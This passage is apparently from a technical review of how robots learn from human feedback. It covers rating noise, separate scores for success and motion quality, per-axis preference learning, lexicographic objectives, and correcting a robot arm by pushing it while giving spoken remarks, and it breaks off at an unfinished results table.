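People also contradict themselves. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, recruited 90 online participants to rate a robot that was trying to press a button. Half rated each three-second clip "good" or "bad", and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. After rating 100 clips, participants saw the same 100 again without warning. Those choosing between "good" and "bad" repeated their rating 76.3% of the time. Those giving scores repeated the exact number only 25.2% of the time,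 but came within one point 58.2% of the time and within two points 77.7% of the time.

Allowing a two-point difference is generous, but the scores still contain information. Two random scores, spread evenly from 0 to 10, would fall within two points about 40% of the time, while two random verdicts of "good" or "bad" would match 50% of the time. Part of the inconsistency was drift, as 27 of the 45 people giving scores and 15 of the 45 giving "good" or "bad" verdicts changed their pattern of ratings significantly between the two rounds.

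With this much inconsistency, a mismatch in one evaluation out of nine would not be surprising. The better argument that the mismatches aren't just noise is that they follow a pattern. Navasardyan and colleagues reexamined RoboArena pairs in which both attempts had succeeded with equal progress but the evaluator still preferred one. Scoring by progress alone matched 20% of these preferences. Also deducting points for retries and for harm, such as collisions and spills, raised the match to 70%. The 20% is an unfairly low baseline, because scoring by progress usually produces a tie when progress is equal. But random guessing would match only 50%, so retries and harm do predict what people prefer.

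This analysis also supports the written comments. People can invent a reason after making a choice, so a comment about a clumsy retry doesn't prove that the retry mattered. In RoboGrade, an AI model drafted the records of retries and harm from the videos, and people reviewed about half of the benchmark's annotations. Writing comments may also improve the ratings. *RobotArena ∞* (2025), a separate project in which people compare videos of simulated robots, found that asking for a written reason made the judgements more accurate.

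Evaluators do not always care about the motion, though. When they rated two successful attempts as equal, RoboGrade's score reproduced only 35% of those ties, while progress alone reproduced 83%. Many people evidently don't count a retry or a small bump against the robot.

Genua, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *Shades of Success*, measured how much of this judgement people share. Fifteen raters each scored 105 simulated attempts from 1 to 5. On a scale where 1 means perfect reliability, a single rater's scores had a reliability of 0.82 across all attempts but only 0.58 across the successful ones. Averaging all 15 raters' scores raised the reliability for successful attempts to 0.95. One person's opinion of how well a robot did a successful task is therefore quite noisy, even though people share a standard. A robot with only one owner can't reduce that noise by averaging scores from many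 people.

### Making a single score more useful

A robot can at least learn how its owner uses the scale. Suppose one person gives 6 for a bad move and 9 for a good one. A robot that treats everything above 5 as praise would learn that both moves were good. Yu and colleagues' correction for the button-pressing scores, called STEADY, works out where each person's dividing line lies:

1. It splits the person's first 20 scores at their average into a "good" group and a "bad" group.
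2. It adds each new score to whichever group leaves the two groups further apart.
3. It replaces the score with a label, "good" or "bad", and a weight. The weight is larger if the score lies on the far side of its group, away from the other group.
4. If a score could plausibly belong to either group, it moves the lowest "good" score into the "bad" group and the highest "bad" score into the "good" group, to reduce the overlap.

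For the generous person above, a 10 would become a strong "good" and an 8 a weaker one.

To test STEADY, Yu and colleagues used TAMER to train a separate robot policy on each participant's feedback, then ran each policy ten times on the real robot. Possible returns ranged from −50 to 14. Policies trained on scores corrected by STEADY earned on average 4.22 points more than those trained on "good" and "bad" ratings, and 5.12 more than those trained on raw scores. Policies trained on scores split at 5 did about as badly as those trained on raw scores. The finer scale therefore helped only after correction for how each person used it. The test covered one simple task and one learning algorithm.

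STEADY clarifies how much a person liked an attempt, but not which part of it they liked.

### Separate labels for success and quality

Several recent projects have collected separate judgements of the motion and the result. In *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*, Valle, Lu and colleagues (2025) had three experts grade 908 successful attempts by VLAs as high, medium or low quality. In some of these attempts, the robot had hit other objects, dropped things repeatedly or apparently succeeded by luck. But the experts graded only successes, so a good motion with the wrong result, such as a steady carry to the wrong shelf, would be recorded only as a failure.

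The dataset in *Eval-Actions* (Liu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) includes failed attempts. It records whether each attempt succeeded, and ten experts also rated the quality of some attempts from 1 to 10. But the experts knew the outcome, and their criteria included task success as well as smoothness, collisions and efficiency. Putting an object on the wrong shelf would therefore count against the robot in both the success label and the quality rating.

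RoboGrade keeps the parts separate, with records of completion, progress, harm, retries and whether the robot could still recover from a failure. It then combines them into a score from 0 to 5:

$$s = B - H - R - u$$

$B$ is 5 for a completed task. For an incomplete task, it is 4 times the fraction of milestones reached. $H$ is 0.5 for minor harm and 2 for severe harm, $R$ is 0.5 for one or two retries and 1 for more, and $u$ is 1 if the robot can no longer recover. A robot that finishes the job but causes severe harm scores 5 − 2 = 3, the same as a robot that handles everything perfectly but misses one of four milestones (4 × 0.75 = 3). A robot learning from this feedback would need the separate records to tell whether to change how it moves or what it achieves.

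Even a label for quality alone combines several criteria, and their importance depends on the task. In Genua and colleagues' study, raters judging how a robot inserted a peg into a hole preferred precise alignment, even when the motion was longer or less smooth. For closing a drawer, they favoured smooth motion. Other researchers have people compare attempts on one named criterion at a time.

Some evidence suggests that robots can learn better motion from quality labels. In simulation, Navasardyan and colleagues trained one policy on the successful attempts with the highest RoboGrade scores and another on successes chosen at random. With the smallest training set, the first policy caused harm in 31.9% of tests and the second in 40.1%, and the first also succeeded slightly more often. But the simulator supplied the labels, and every attempt the first policy learned from had reached its goal,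 so the experiment did not test whether a robot could learn the motion from an attempt that ended in the wrong place.

### Watching is not the same as teaching

Almost all of these people judged a robot that did not learn from them while they watched. Yu and colleagues used the button-pressing scores for training, but only afterwards. The people in the lobby came closer to teaching because they had controlled the arm themselves, but no robot then practised the task under their guidance.

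This matters because people's feedback depends on what the learner has done before, as MacGlashan and colleagues found with virtual dogs. Ratings of progress may be less affected, since they refer to a fixed end point, but these studies did not test that. They also prompted people for every rating, while a person teaching a robot at home may offer only one remark. Some newer systems estimate progress automatically, so the person would need to give only one of the two ratings.

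None of the studies gave a learning robot separate human ratings for progress and quality and then checked what it changed. A direct test would have some people teach with these two ratings and others with a single score. After a robot carried a mug steadily to the wrong shelf and was rated, the researchers could check whether separate ratings made it more likely to choose a different shelf and keep the steady motion.

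## Comparing attempts on one named quality at a time

Many robots learn from preference labels, each recording which of two attempts a person judged better. Like a single score, a label covers the whole attempt, so it doesn't separate how the robot moved from what it achieved.

Suppose attempt A carries the mug smoothly but misses the shelf, while attempt B is jerky but puts the mug in the right place. The person prefers B. Say smoothness is 0.9 for A and 0.4 for B, and success is 0 for A and 1 for B. A robot with a linear reward function and the Bradley-Terry model changes the weight on each feature by

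$$\Delta w_i = \alpha\,\big(1 - P(B)\big)\,\big(\phi_i(B) - \phi_i(A)\big)$$

where $P(B)$ is the probability the robot had given to that choice and α is the learning rate. If both weights start at 0 and α is 1, the weight on success rises to 0.5 and the weight on smoothness falls to −0.25. The robot now scores a jerky success at 0.4 and a smooth success at 0.275. It would rather be jerky, although the person never objected to smoothness.

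Further labels can correct this. If the person later compares two successful attempts and picks the smoother one, the weight on smoothness goes up again. But such pairs are rare while the robot still fails often. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, describe the more general problem that a learned reward often gives weight to features that merely happened to accompany the preferred attempts. They have the person add a reason, such as "avoids collisions", and train the reward on the features that match it. When the accidental patterns changed, rewards learned this way were up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives.

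Another remedy is to ask one question about placement and another about smoothness. A person can then say that B was better on placement and A on smoothness without either answer counting against the other.

### Freeform Preference Learning

*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) presents a complete training method built on such comparisons. The Stanford team showed people side-by-side videos of two full attempts. People judged the attempts on several preference axes, each a named quality such as speed or placement, and could also mark them as equal. For a toast-plating task, people named the axes themselves.

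The reward model is a neural network that takes images and text. It receives the camera images from one attempt and a question such as "What is the score for speed?" It then gives each moment a score based on the images up to that point, and the sum is the attempt's score for speed. Because the axis is part of the question, one network can handle all the axes, including different names for the same quality. For each pair of attempts, training minimises

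$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \sigma\big(r(\tau_k^{+} \mid l_k) - r(\tau_k^{-} \mid l_k)\big)$$

Here $l_k$ is the name of an axis, $\tau_k^{+}$ is the attempt the person preferred on it, $\tau_k^{-}$ is the other attempt, and σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. This is the Bradley-Terry model applied once per axis. For the mug, A is the preferred attempt in the smoothness term and B is the preferred attempt in the placement term. If the model gives both attempts the same smoothness score, the smoothness term is 0.69, and if it scores A 2 points higher, the term is 0.13.

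The model may not separate one quality from another. If every smooth attempt in the data missed the shelf, the model could learn to treat an empty shelf as a sign of smoothness.

Next comes the policy, which learns to imitate every attempt in the data, good or bad, with its scores attached:

$$\max_\theta \sum_t \log \pi_\theta\big(a_t \mid s_t,\; l_1, r_1, \dots, l_K, r_K\big)$$

Torne and colleagues rescale the scores on each axis so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it, then add the scores to the robot's instruction as text. Attempt A might be stored with "smoothness: 1.2, placement: −0.9" and attempt B with "smoothness: −1.1, placement: 1.0". To get a smooth carry to the right shelf, the user asks for smoothness 1.2 and placement 1.0. Physical Intelligence's Recap conditions its policy in a similar way, but on a single advantage label.

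Finally, the robot makes new attempts with the trained policy, people compare them, and the cycle repeats. People's criteria can change between rounds. When the robot was learning to fold shorts, early labels were mostly about whether each fold happened, and later ones were more about wrinkles and alignment.

### Results on a real arm

The team tested the method on a Franka robot arm with four tasks: setting a table, moving toast to a plate, folding shorts and putting a cube into one of three bowls. The cube task began without demonstrations, and each of the others started from 100 to 148 demonstrations of varying quality. People compared 239 to 325 pairs of attempts for each task.

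Plain imitation copied the demonstrations, and filtered imitation also copied the robot's own successful attempts. Two further baselines asked people which attempt was better overall, then trained the policy in the same way as the new method. One of these used the same number of video pairs. The other used roughly as many labels, except on the shorts, which required several times as many pairs. The success rates, from 20 trials per method and task, were:

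| Task | Plain imitation | Filtered imitation | Overall preference, same pairs | Overall preference, more pairs | Separate axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the table | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Plate toast | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Fold shorts | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Cube into a bowl | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Average | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.75 |

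The problem with overall preferences is clearest in the toast task. In one attempt, the robot might pick up the toast with its gripper fingers, which is unhygienic, while in another it might use the spatula but drop the toast. People had no clear way to say which was better overall, and policies trained on their answers did worse than plain imitation. On the table task, policies trained only on success put things in the right places but often dropped the plates.

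The cube task favours the method. The user asked for a particular bowl by requesting a high score on that bowl's axis, and a policy with one overall score has no input for the colour, so its success rate should be close to one in three, as it roughly was. Without the cube task, the averages are 0.73 for separate axes, 0.40 for filtered imitation and 0.39 for the better of the two overall-preference baselines. That is still a large gap, but the shorts task adds little certainty to it, since the difference between 11 and 6 successes in 20 could be chance.

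The advantage was also much smaller in a simulated task where the robot had to put bread and then a can into the correct boxes without dropping them. The robot succeeded 84% of the time using separate axes and 73% or 79% of the time using overall preferences, with standard errors of up to 9 points.

In the same simulation, Torne and colleagues averaged the scores from all the axes into one number and gave more weight to imitating attempts with a high average. This approach succeeded only 18% of the time, probably mainly because of the training method rather than the averaging. The overall-preference policies also used one number, but they received it as an input and did far better. A fairer test of averaging would give the policy the average score as an input too.

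### Learning speed from the wrong peg

The experiment most relevant to "nice and steady, but not there" was another simulation, in which a robot had to place a nut on the right-hand of two pegs. The 200 demonstrations included fast and slow placements on the left-hand peg but only slow ones on the right. To place the nut quickly on the right-hand peg, the robot had to learn speed from attempts that ended on the wrong peg.

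After people compared 100 pairs of attempts on speed and choice of peg, the policy succeeded every time when asked for high speed and the right peg, taking 253 time steps on average. The two policies trained on overall preferences took 392 and 396 steps and succeeded 95% and 89% of the time. The new policy was also faster than any demonstration that used the right peg.

This is good evidence that a robot can keep the method from a failed attempt and change the goal. But the evidence covers only one pair of qualities in a simple simulation, where the reward model received exact positions instead of images and had a separate output for each axis. The two placements also need similar movements. A steady carry to the upper shelf may be less useful for learning to reach a lower shelf behind a row of glasses.

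Torne and colleagues then requested the left peg from the same policy, without retraining it. It again succeeded every time, in 242 steps on average. The overall-preference policies succeeded 96% and 97% of the time but took 391 and 377 steps, presumably because requesting a low overall score amounted to requesting the wrong peg. This would not work with three bowls, because a low score would not identify which bowl was wanted.

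Steering also depends on requesting scores that the policy can act on. The raw scores have no upper limit, so a user could ask for a number far beyond anything in the training data. Rescaling helps, because a request for 2 then always means two standard deviations above average. But rescaling does not show whether a combination of scores is possible. A robot may have been trained on very fast attempts and very careful ones, yet be unable to move both very fast and very carefully. Torne and colleagues list the choice of scores as an unsolved problem.

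### More questions, more work

Asking about several axes takes longer per pair but less time per label, because people watch the videos only once. Torne and colleagues found that a single overall preference took people about 1.85 times as long as each per-axis label. In the toast task, people gave 1,477 labels on 295 pairs, or about five per pair, so each pair probably took about 2.7 times as long as it would have with one question. The fairest comparison on time is therefore with the overall-preference baseline that used more pairs, which took more of people's time and still did much worse on all four real tasks.

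When people name their own axes, the names also overlap. People used 41 different names for the toast task, which the researchers grouped into six topics, and some were synonyms, such as "fast" and "speed". The reward model can treat synonyms alike because it starts from a network trained on ordinary language. For the policy, the researchers choose a short list of representative axes, by hand or with automatic summaries.

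Some overlaps are harder to remove. Smoothness, care and damage to the toast are different qualities, but one clumsy movement can worsen all three, and a weighted sum would penalize that movement three times. A policy that receives the scores separately avoids this, although a user could still request an unlikely mixture, such as great care with a lot of damage. The current policy also accepts only the qualities chosen for its training, so a person who starts to care about noise would have to wait for the next round of training.

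### Asking for one improvement

In everyday life, people are more likely to say "put it further left" than to compare two videos on five qualities. Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) trained a robot on such remarks in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*. Each remark asks for one improvement to an attempt the person has just seen.

Their system represents each attempt as a point and each remark as an arrow in the same space. It learns this space from pairs of attempts, each with a sentence describing how the two differ, so that adding the arrow for "move farther from the stove" to one attempt leads to an attempt that stays farther away. When a person makes that remark, the robot adds the arrow to the current attempt and treats the resulting imaginary attempt as the preferred one. It also infers that this improvement mattered more than others the person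 could have asked for.

This largely avoids the problem with the smooth miss. When the person says "put it further left", the robot compares attempt A with an imaginary version of A that ends further left and is otherwise the same. Both are equally smooth, so the comparison does not count against smoothness. This works only if the arrows keep the qualities separate. In two simulations, the system matched remarks to the direction of change about 85% and 83% of the time.

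Ten people tested the method on a real robot arm that had to take a spoon from a hook without passing over a pan. Their average survey scores for it were 23.9% higher than for ordinary comparisons, and each answer took 11.3% less time even though they had to type it. They also preferred the behaviour that the robot chose after learning from remarks. But eight of them found ordinary comparisons convenient, while only six said the same of remarks. The robot could also choose from only 32 recorded attempts.

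Each remark concerns one quality, but the robot combines everything it learns into a single reward. A user who wants a fast carry today and a careful one tomorrow must give more feedback to change the balance between speed and care. The method also cannot use the praise in "nice and steady, but not there", because it learns only from requests for improvement.

### Separating the task from the style

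Other systems let the user adjust how the robot does a task without changing the task itself. The benchmark *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026) defines a preference about a skill as one that changes how the robot does something but still lets it complete the task. One example is placing a mug with the handle facing outward.

*TacStyle* (Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network to represent the style of each demonstration as one number. Training keeps the gap between two numbers proportional to the difference between the two motions. A language model then selects the number that fits the user's request. It needs descriptions of only the two extremes, such as a very loose and a very tight fold.

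With this scale, a robot folding a T-shirt with a person could loosen the fold a little each time it was told "a bit more loosely than before". A policy that received the same words directly soon settled on one tightness, whether the request was for a tighter or looser fold. But the requests came from a language model, not real users, and the system handles only one quality.

*TacStyle* also depends on demonstrations that differ mainly in style. It measures the difference between two motions by the average distance between their positions and sensor readings at matching times. If some demonstrations took the mug to the upper shelf and others to the lower one, the choice of shelf would probably account for most of the measured "style" difference.

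Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation*, examined what happens to style when a robot learns a new task. They trained a VLA on demonstrations with style labels such as "grasp low" or "grasp high", neither of them better. Then they trained it further on a new task whose demonstrations contained both styles but no labels for them.

On the new task, the policy followed the requested grasp height 88% of the time before this extra training and 50% afterwards, which is no better than chance. Its task success rate rose from 85% to 95%, so an evaluation that recorded only success would have counted the change as an improvement.

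To solve this, the researchers trained the original model to recognise styles as well as perform them. It then labelled the new demonstrations itself, with 96.4% accuracy on average. After training on these labels, the policy followed the requested grasp height 90% of the time and still completed 95% of the tasks. Across five kinds of preference, it followed 83.8% of requests, against 59.4% for a policy trained without the extra labels, and the two completed tasks at nearly the same rate. On a real arm, it followed the request in 37 of 40 trials, against 21 of 40 for the other policy.

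Hong and colleagues also combined a request about release height with one about placement in the centre or a corner. The policy completed the task and followed both requests in 88.8% of trials. Every combination had appeared in training, so this test was easier than the one with the pegs.

Placement counts as style in this experiment because an object anywhere on the plate completes the task, but the person with the mug wants it in a particular place. What the person asked for determines whether a quality is part of the goal or part of how the robot reaches it, so a list of axes cannot specify this in advance.

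### Who decides how much each quality counts?

Separate scores for each quality don't determine which qualities the robot should favour when it cannot score well on all of them. In Torne and colleagues' system, whoever types in the requested scores decides. *Promptable Behaviors* (2023) instead infers the balance from the user's choices. The user compares two groups of attempts, each produced with different weights on the robot's objectives, and the system uses the Bradley-Terry model to estimate which weights the user favours. Groups with distinct differences are easier to judge than two single attempts.

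This uses overall preferences again, but with less risk, because the robot has already learned what each objective means and only has to learn how much weight to give it. If the system also keeps every weight at zero or above, a preference for the jerky success can reduce the weight on smoothness but can't make the robot treat smoothness as a fault.

Any set of weights still treats failure as a fixed loss of points, which other qualities can offset if they are worth enough. With a weight of 2 on smoothness and 3 on the right shelf, a perfectly smooth carry to the wrong shelf scores 2 and the clumsiest success scores 3. If speed and quietness are added, each worth up to 2, a perfect carry to the wrong shelf scores 6, while the clumsiest success still scores 3. A designer can prevent this by making success worth more than everything else combined, but only if the combined score for everything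 else has a known limit.

### Putting the end before the means

A ranked ordering prevents a gain in a less important quality from making up for a loss in a more important one. The robot compares attempts on the most important quality and considers the next one only if they tie. Researchers call this a lexicographic ordering because dictionaries order words in the same way. If success ranks first and smoothness second, a jerky success beats a smooth failure, and a smooth success beats both. Preferring the jerky success to the smooth failure doesn't count against smoothness, because the robot never compares those two attempts on it.

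*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines the goal as a policy that maximises the first reward and, among all policies that do so, maximises the second. For robots with an arm on a moving base, *Hierarchical Task Model Predictive Control for Sequential Mobile Manipulation Tasks* (2026) describes a common way to compute such a solution. The robot optimises the top objective, then optimises the next under a constraint that protects the first result.

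Exact ties are rare, however. If placement is measured in millimetres, a mug one millimetre closer to the middle of the shelf would outrank any improvement in smoothness. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design*, by Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), therefore treats two attempts as tied if they differ by no more than a set margin, usually one standard deviation. Their program compares attempts this way and trains a reward model on the resulting labels. On four simulated robot control tasks, this matched or slightly outperformed a weighted sum.

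The reward model still produces a single score, but it now also learns from pairs of attempts that reach the same result in different ways. These comparisons teach it to give smoothness the right weight.

Margins can produce a cycle of results that no reward function can reproduce. Suppose the margin is 1 cm and three carries end 0, 1 and 2 cm from the target, each smoother than the one before. The second carry beats the first because they tie on placement and the second is smoother. The third beats the second for the same reason. But the first beats the third because it ends 2 cm closer to the target, which is more than the margin.

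*Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality* (2025) is the closest robot example of putting the goal first. The robot imitates the style of demonstrations only as far as its task performance stays close to the best it can achieve. An adjustable penalty enforces this limit during training. On ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot, the method reduced mechanical energy by 14.5% and produced a more agile gait. However, the robot learned the style from demonstrations rather than from comments on its attempts.

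Jia and How (2026), in *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences*, applied a ranked ordering to a finished policy without retraining it. The policy proposes 16 possible paths, and the system adjusts each one in the direction

$$d = \nabla f + \lambda \nabla g$$

moving against $d$ in small steps. Here $f$ is the cost of ignoring the user's preference, and $g$ is the cost of an infeasible path, such as one over a high kerb. The multiplier λ is 0 when following the preference already keeps the path feasible enough. Otherwise it is just large enough to make $g$ fall at the required rate. The system then discards the least feasible paths, then those that fit the preference worst, and finally chooses by progress towards the goal.

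In a simulation of 60 deliveries, the user wanted the robot to keep off lawns. With the ranked ordering, the robot completed 56 deliveries on average and drove 2.6 m on grass per delivery. With the best weighted sums, it completed 50 or 51 and drove over 6 m on grass. The ranked ordering made the robot drive about 9 m further per delivery, however. On tasks with a robot arm, a well-tuned weighted sum did as well as the ranking, probably because the tasks were short and the costs varied little. The ranking's main benefit there was that it needed less tuning.

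Jia and How's ordering ranks the user's preference above progress towards the goal. A robot could satisfy this ordering by standing still, so the system includes measures against that, such as the option to discard paths that go nowhere. Even so, in three of 180 deliveries the steering led the robot into a low-cost area from which it could not get back onto the pavement.

Reinforcement learning with ranked objectives can also fail to reach the goal. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) reports this problem in earlier methods, which also lacked theoretical guarantees because the standard equation for calculating values does not apply to them. The paper proposes fixes that help in many cases.

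A single ranking may not suit the whole task either. In *Multi-Phase Multi-Objective Dexterous Manipulation with Adaptive Hierarchical Curriculum*, Tao, Zhang and Zhang (2022) let the ranking of objectives change between phases as a robot arm handled an object among obstacles. This improved performance and learning speed, both in simulation and on the real arm. With the mug, avoiding the glasses might rank first while the robot carries it, and exact placement once it reaches the shelf.

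The end result should not always rank first. Most people would rather find their mug intact on the wrong shelf than broken on the right one, so preventing damage should rank above correct placement, and smoothness should rank below both. In the toast example, ranking the end result first would favour the robot that delivered the toast with its fingers over the one that used the spatula and dropped it, but someone who cares about hygiene might want neither piece.

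## A push on the arm, and the words that explain it

A person standing beside a robot can correct it during an attempt instead of waiting to compare that attempt with another. If the arm is carrying the mug too high above the counter, they can press it down. Many arms that work near people will give way, because the controller acts like a spring between the arm and its planned path. But the spring also pulls the arm back to its old height when the person lets go, so they have to keep pressing until the mug reaches the shelf.

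In 2017, Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues proposed in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* that a robot should treat a push on its arm as evidence about what the person wants. The robot uses the push to update its reward weights, then plans how to carry the object the rest of the way with the new weights.

### How a push changes the weights

The method has four steps:

1. The robot follows the path that scores best under its current weights.
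2. When the person pushes, the robot assumes that they wanted its path bent smoothly through the new position. Both ends stay fixed, so a push can correct only the means.
3. It adds up each feature along both paths and subtracts the planned path's total from the bent path's.
4. It multiplies the difference by a learning rate, adds the result to the weight and plans again.

For each feature $i$, the weight changes by

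$$\Delta w_i = \alpha\,\Delta\Phi_i, \qquad \Delta\Phi_i = \Phi_i(\xi_H) - \Phi_i(\xi_R)$$

Here $\xi_R$ is the robot's planned path, $\xi_H$ is the path as bent by the push, $\Phi_i$ is the total of feature $i$ along a path, and α is the learning rate. If pressing the mug down raises the total for "closeness to the counter" by 0.6 and α is 1, the weight on that feature goes up by 0.6.

The rule comes from the model of the person as a noisily rational chooser, with two additions. People avoid effort, so they are less likely to make a large correction than a small one. And the true weights are probably near the robot's current estimate, with variance α. After an approximation, the robot looks for the change $x$ in each weight that maximises

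$$x\,\Delta\Phi_i - \frac{x^2}{2\alpha}$$

The first term favours moving the weight in the direction of the push, and the second penalises moving far from the current estimate. The two balance at $x = \alpha\,\Delta\Phi_i$.

Changing a weight affects more of the task than bending the path does. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that, after a person pushes it away from one obstacle, also keeps further from the next. In one of the paper's simulations, a robot needed four corrections to learn to keep a cup of coffee away from a laptop. A robot that only bent its path after each push needed more corrections and more effort from the simulated person.

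### Ten people and a cup

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people, all with technical backgrounds, and a real robot arm carrying a cup. The arm tilted the cup in one task, carried it too high in another and passed over a laptop in the third. Participants first saw the target motion, then tried to produce it with as little pushing as possible. They did each task twice with the learning robot and twice with an arm that sprang back to its original path.

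With the learning robot, people used less force, spent less time pushing and got closer to the desired motion (p < 0.0001 for each). On a seven-point scale, their average rating of how well the robot understood them rose from 1.7 to 5.1, and their rating of it as a collaborator rose from 1.8 to 4.8. They didn't find it more predictable, and one participant said that after a hard enough push the arm seemed to "fall into another mode".

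The comparison is a weak test because a robot that learns ought to beat one that can't. The tasks also didn't require the robot to work out which feature a push was about, which is the hardest part of interpreting one. The robot used only two features in each task, one of them speed, and had to learn a single weight.

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, a 2025 study of 60 people supervising a robot as it picked up and placed objects, examined another common assumption, that people intervene only when the robot departs significantly from what they want. It found that people were more sensitive to flaws in the behaviour of a highly competent robot. An owner may therefore push a good robot over a small error that they would let a clumsy one make. The teachers of the virtual dogs similarly judged the same step differently depending on the dog's history.

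### One feature per push

A push on a robot arm rarely changes only one thing. Someone who presses the mug down may also tilt it and pull it towards themselves. If closeness to the counter rises by 0.6 and uprightness falls by 0.4, the 2017 rule raises the weight on closeness and lowers the weight on uprightness. The robot then learns that spilling matters less, and the person has to correct that too.

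In 2018 the same research group proposed updating only one weight per push. The researchers first scale the features so that their changes are comparable, and the robot then updates the weight on the feature that changed most. In the mug example, it raises the weight on closeness to the counter and leaves uprightness alone. Ideally, the robot would work out how its best path would shift if each weight changed, then pick the weight whose shift best matches the push, but this takes too long to compute while a person is holding the arm.

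Losey and colleagues compared the two rules in a simulation where the person wanted the coffee closer to the table but also tended to pull it towards their body. A robot that updated every weight needed correcting in an average of 5.24 time steps, compared with 3.56 for a robot that updated a single weight. When the simulated person made perfect corrections, the two robots behaved identically.

The 2018 paper also compared the rules in tests with real people. According to its abstract, reproduced in CHAI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018), people who taught one feature at a time did better, especially on tasks that required changing several features. Teaching this way can work for those tasks because the rule allows a different feature for each moment of a push, so the person can fix the height first and the tilt a second later.

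The shortcut fails when the side effect is larger than the intended change. Suppose a driver steers a car away from a traffic cone and into a puddle. If the distance to the cone improves by 0.6 and the distance to the puddle worsens by 0.7, the car updates only the puddle weight. It learns that the driver minds puddles less and learns nothing about cones. No rule based only on the size of the changes can avoid this, but the driver could prevent it by saying "stay away from the cones".

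### How QuickLAP adds the words

Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, a project at MIT, combine the push with a spoken remark. They developed the system mainly for a simulated car, where the "push" is a turn of the steering wheel or a press on a pedal, and they also tried it on a simulated robot arm. It works as follows:

1. The system computes how much the correction changed each feature and transcribes what the person said.
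2. A language model, GPT-4o, receives the remark and the feature changes. It marks each feature as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). These marks form the mask.
3. In a second call, the model also receives the current weights. For each feature it proposes a shift $\mu$, meaning how much the weight should change, and a confidence $m$ between 0 and 1.
4. The mask sets the prior precision Λ, which is how firmly the robot holds on to each current weight. Precision is low for relevant features and very high for the others.
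5. The confidence sets the language variance $\sigma^2$, which is how much error the robot expects in the proposed shift.
6. The robot combines all of this in one formula and plans again.

Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the variance is

$$\sigma^2 = k^2\left(\frac{1-m}{m}\right)^2$$

where $k$ is a setting. With $k$ = 1, a confidence of 0.5 gives a variance of 1, a confidence of 0.76 gives 0.1, and a confidence of 0.24 gives 10.

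To find the new weight, Abi Nader and colleagues add one term to the expression from the push-only method. The robot now looks for the change $x$ that maximises

$$x\,\Delta\Phi_i - \frac{\Lambda_i x^2}{2} - \frac{(\mu_i - x)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}$$

The last term penalises a change that differs from the one the words suggested, and the penalty is heavier when the language model is more confident. Setting the slope to zero gives the update:

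$$x = \frac{\sigma_i^2\,\Delta\Phi_i + \mu_i}{\Lambda_i\,\sigma_i^2 + 1}$$

This is a weighted average of the change that the push alone would cause, $\Delta\Phi_i / \Lambda_i$, and the change that the words suggest, $\mu_i$. The weight on $\mu_i$ is $1/(\Lambda_i\sigma_i^2 + 1)$.

The arithmetic is instant, so the delay comes from processing the language. Recording the remark takes about a second, transcribing it takes one or two more, and each of the two calls to the language model takes 0.4 to 1.5 seconds. The robot therefore learns roughly three to six seconds after the person starts to speak. A robot slowly carrying something across a kitchen can still adjust the rest of its path, but a car may have already passed the next cone.

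### "Stay away from the cones" in numbers

Suppose a driver steers away from a cone and the car drifts out of the middle of its lane. The correction raises the cone feature by 0.6 and lowers the lane feature by 0.4. The driver says, "Stay away from the cones." The language model marks the cone as relevant and the lane as irrelevant. It proposes a shift of 0.8 for the cone, with fairly high confidence.

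| | Cone | Lane |
|---|---|---|
| Change caused by the push, $\Delta\Phi$ | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Shift suggested by the words, $\mu$ | +0.8 | 0 |
| Language variance, $\sigma^2$ | 0.1 | 10 |
| Prior precision, Λ | 1 | 100 |
| New change in weight, push alone (prior variance 1) | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| New change in weight, push and words | +0.78 | −0.004 |

For the cone, the update is (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.8) / (1 × 0.1 + 1) = 0.86 / 1.1, or about 0.78. The words count for 91% of the average and the push for 9%. For the lane, it is (10 × −0.4 + 0) / (100 × 10 + 1) = −4 / 1,001, or about −0.004. The robot learns to avoid cones, and its learned preference about lanes hardly changes.

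The mask alone would protect the lane's weight. With a precision of 100 and no proposed shift, the push would lower it by 0.4 / 100 = 0.004, the same as in the full update. The shift matters for the cone, where it raises the change from 0.6 to 0.78. In the settings that Abi Nader and colleagues published, the precision for an irrelevant feature is about a million instead of 100. The push then has practically no effect on that feature's weight, even if the language model was wrong to mark the feature irrelevant.

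### Results with simulated people

Abi Nader and colleagues rescaled the learned and true weights so that only their relative sizes counted, then measured the error between them, where 0 is a perfect match.

In the robot arm simulation, the arm had to put a block at a target, but an obstacle stood on the direct route. Steering around it took the block further from the target for a while. A robot that learned from this correction alone could again confuse means with end, concluding that reaching the target mattered less when the person objected only to the route.

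Learning from the push alone left an error of 0.102, and adding the mask only reduced it to 0.100. The full method reduced it to 0.044. The remarks could be as simple as "Go left" or "AHH!", two of the six that the researchers used.

The driving simulation had four road scenes of increasing complexity. The errors after four corrections, averaged over six remarks, were:

| Scene | Push alone | Push and mask | Full method |
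|---|---|---|---|
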